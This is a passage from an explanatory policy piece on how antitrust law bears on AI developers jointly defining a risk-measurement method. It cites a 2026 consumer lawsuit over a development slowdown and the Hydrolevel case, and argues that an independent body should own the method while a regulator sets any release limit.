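If developers wrote the method together, they would need to avoid violating antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

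The lawsuit concerns slowing development. Agreeing on how to define harm and measure risk is legally much safer than agreeing not to release systems, because companies that use the same formula can still decide what to release and when. If they also agree to delay any system whose estimate exceeds a limit, customers could say that competitors had jointly restricted supply.

A company that controls how a technical standard is interpreted can use it against competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held the society, which now helps write the nuclear standard, liable for a misleading interpretation of its boiler code. An executive of a dominant manufacturer had helped arrange the interpretation, and salespeople then used it against a smaller rival's product. An AI developer could similarly push for a baseline or test that makes a new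 competitor's system look dangerous.

These risks are another reason for independent ownership. Developers could contribute evidence and comment on drafts, while a body they do not control would choose the method and a regulator would set any limit on release. Developers could also send their estimates to the regulator before release and publish them afterwards, so competitors would not learn one another's plans.
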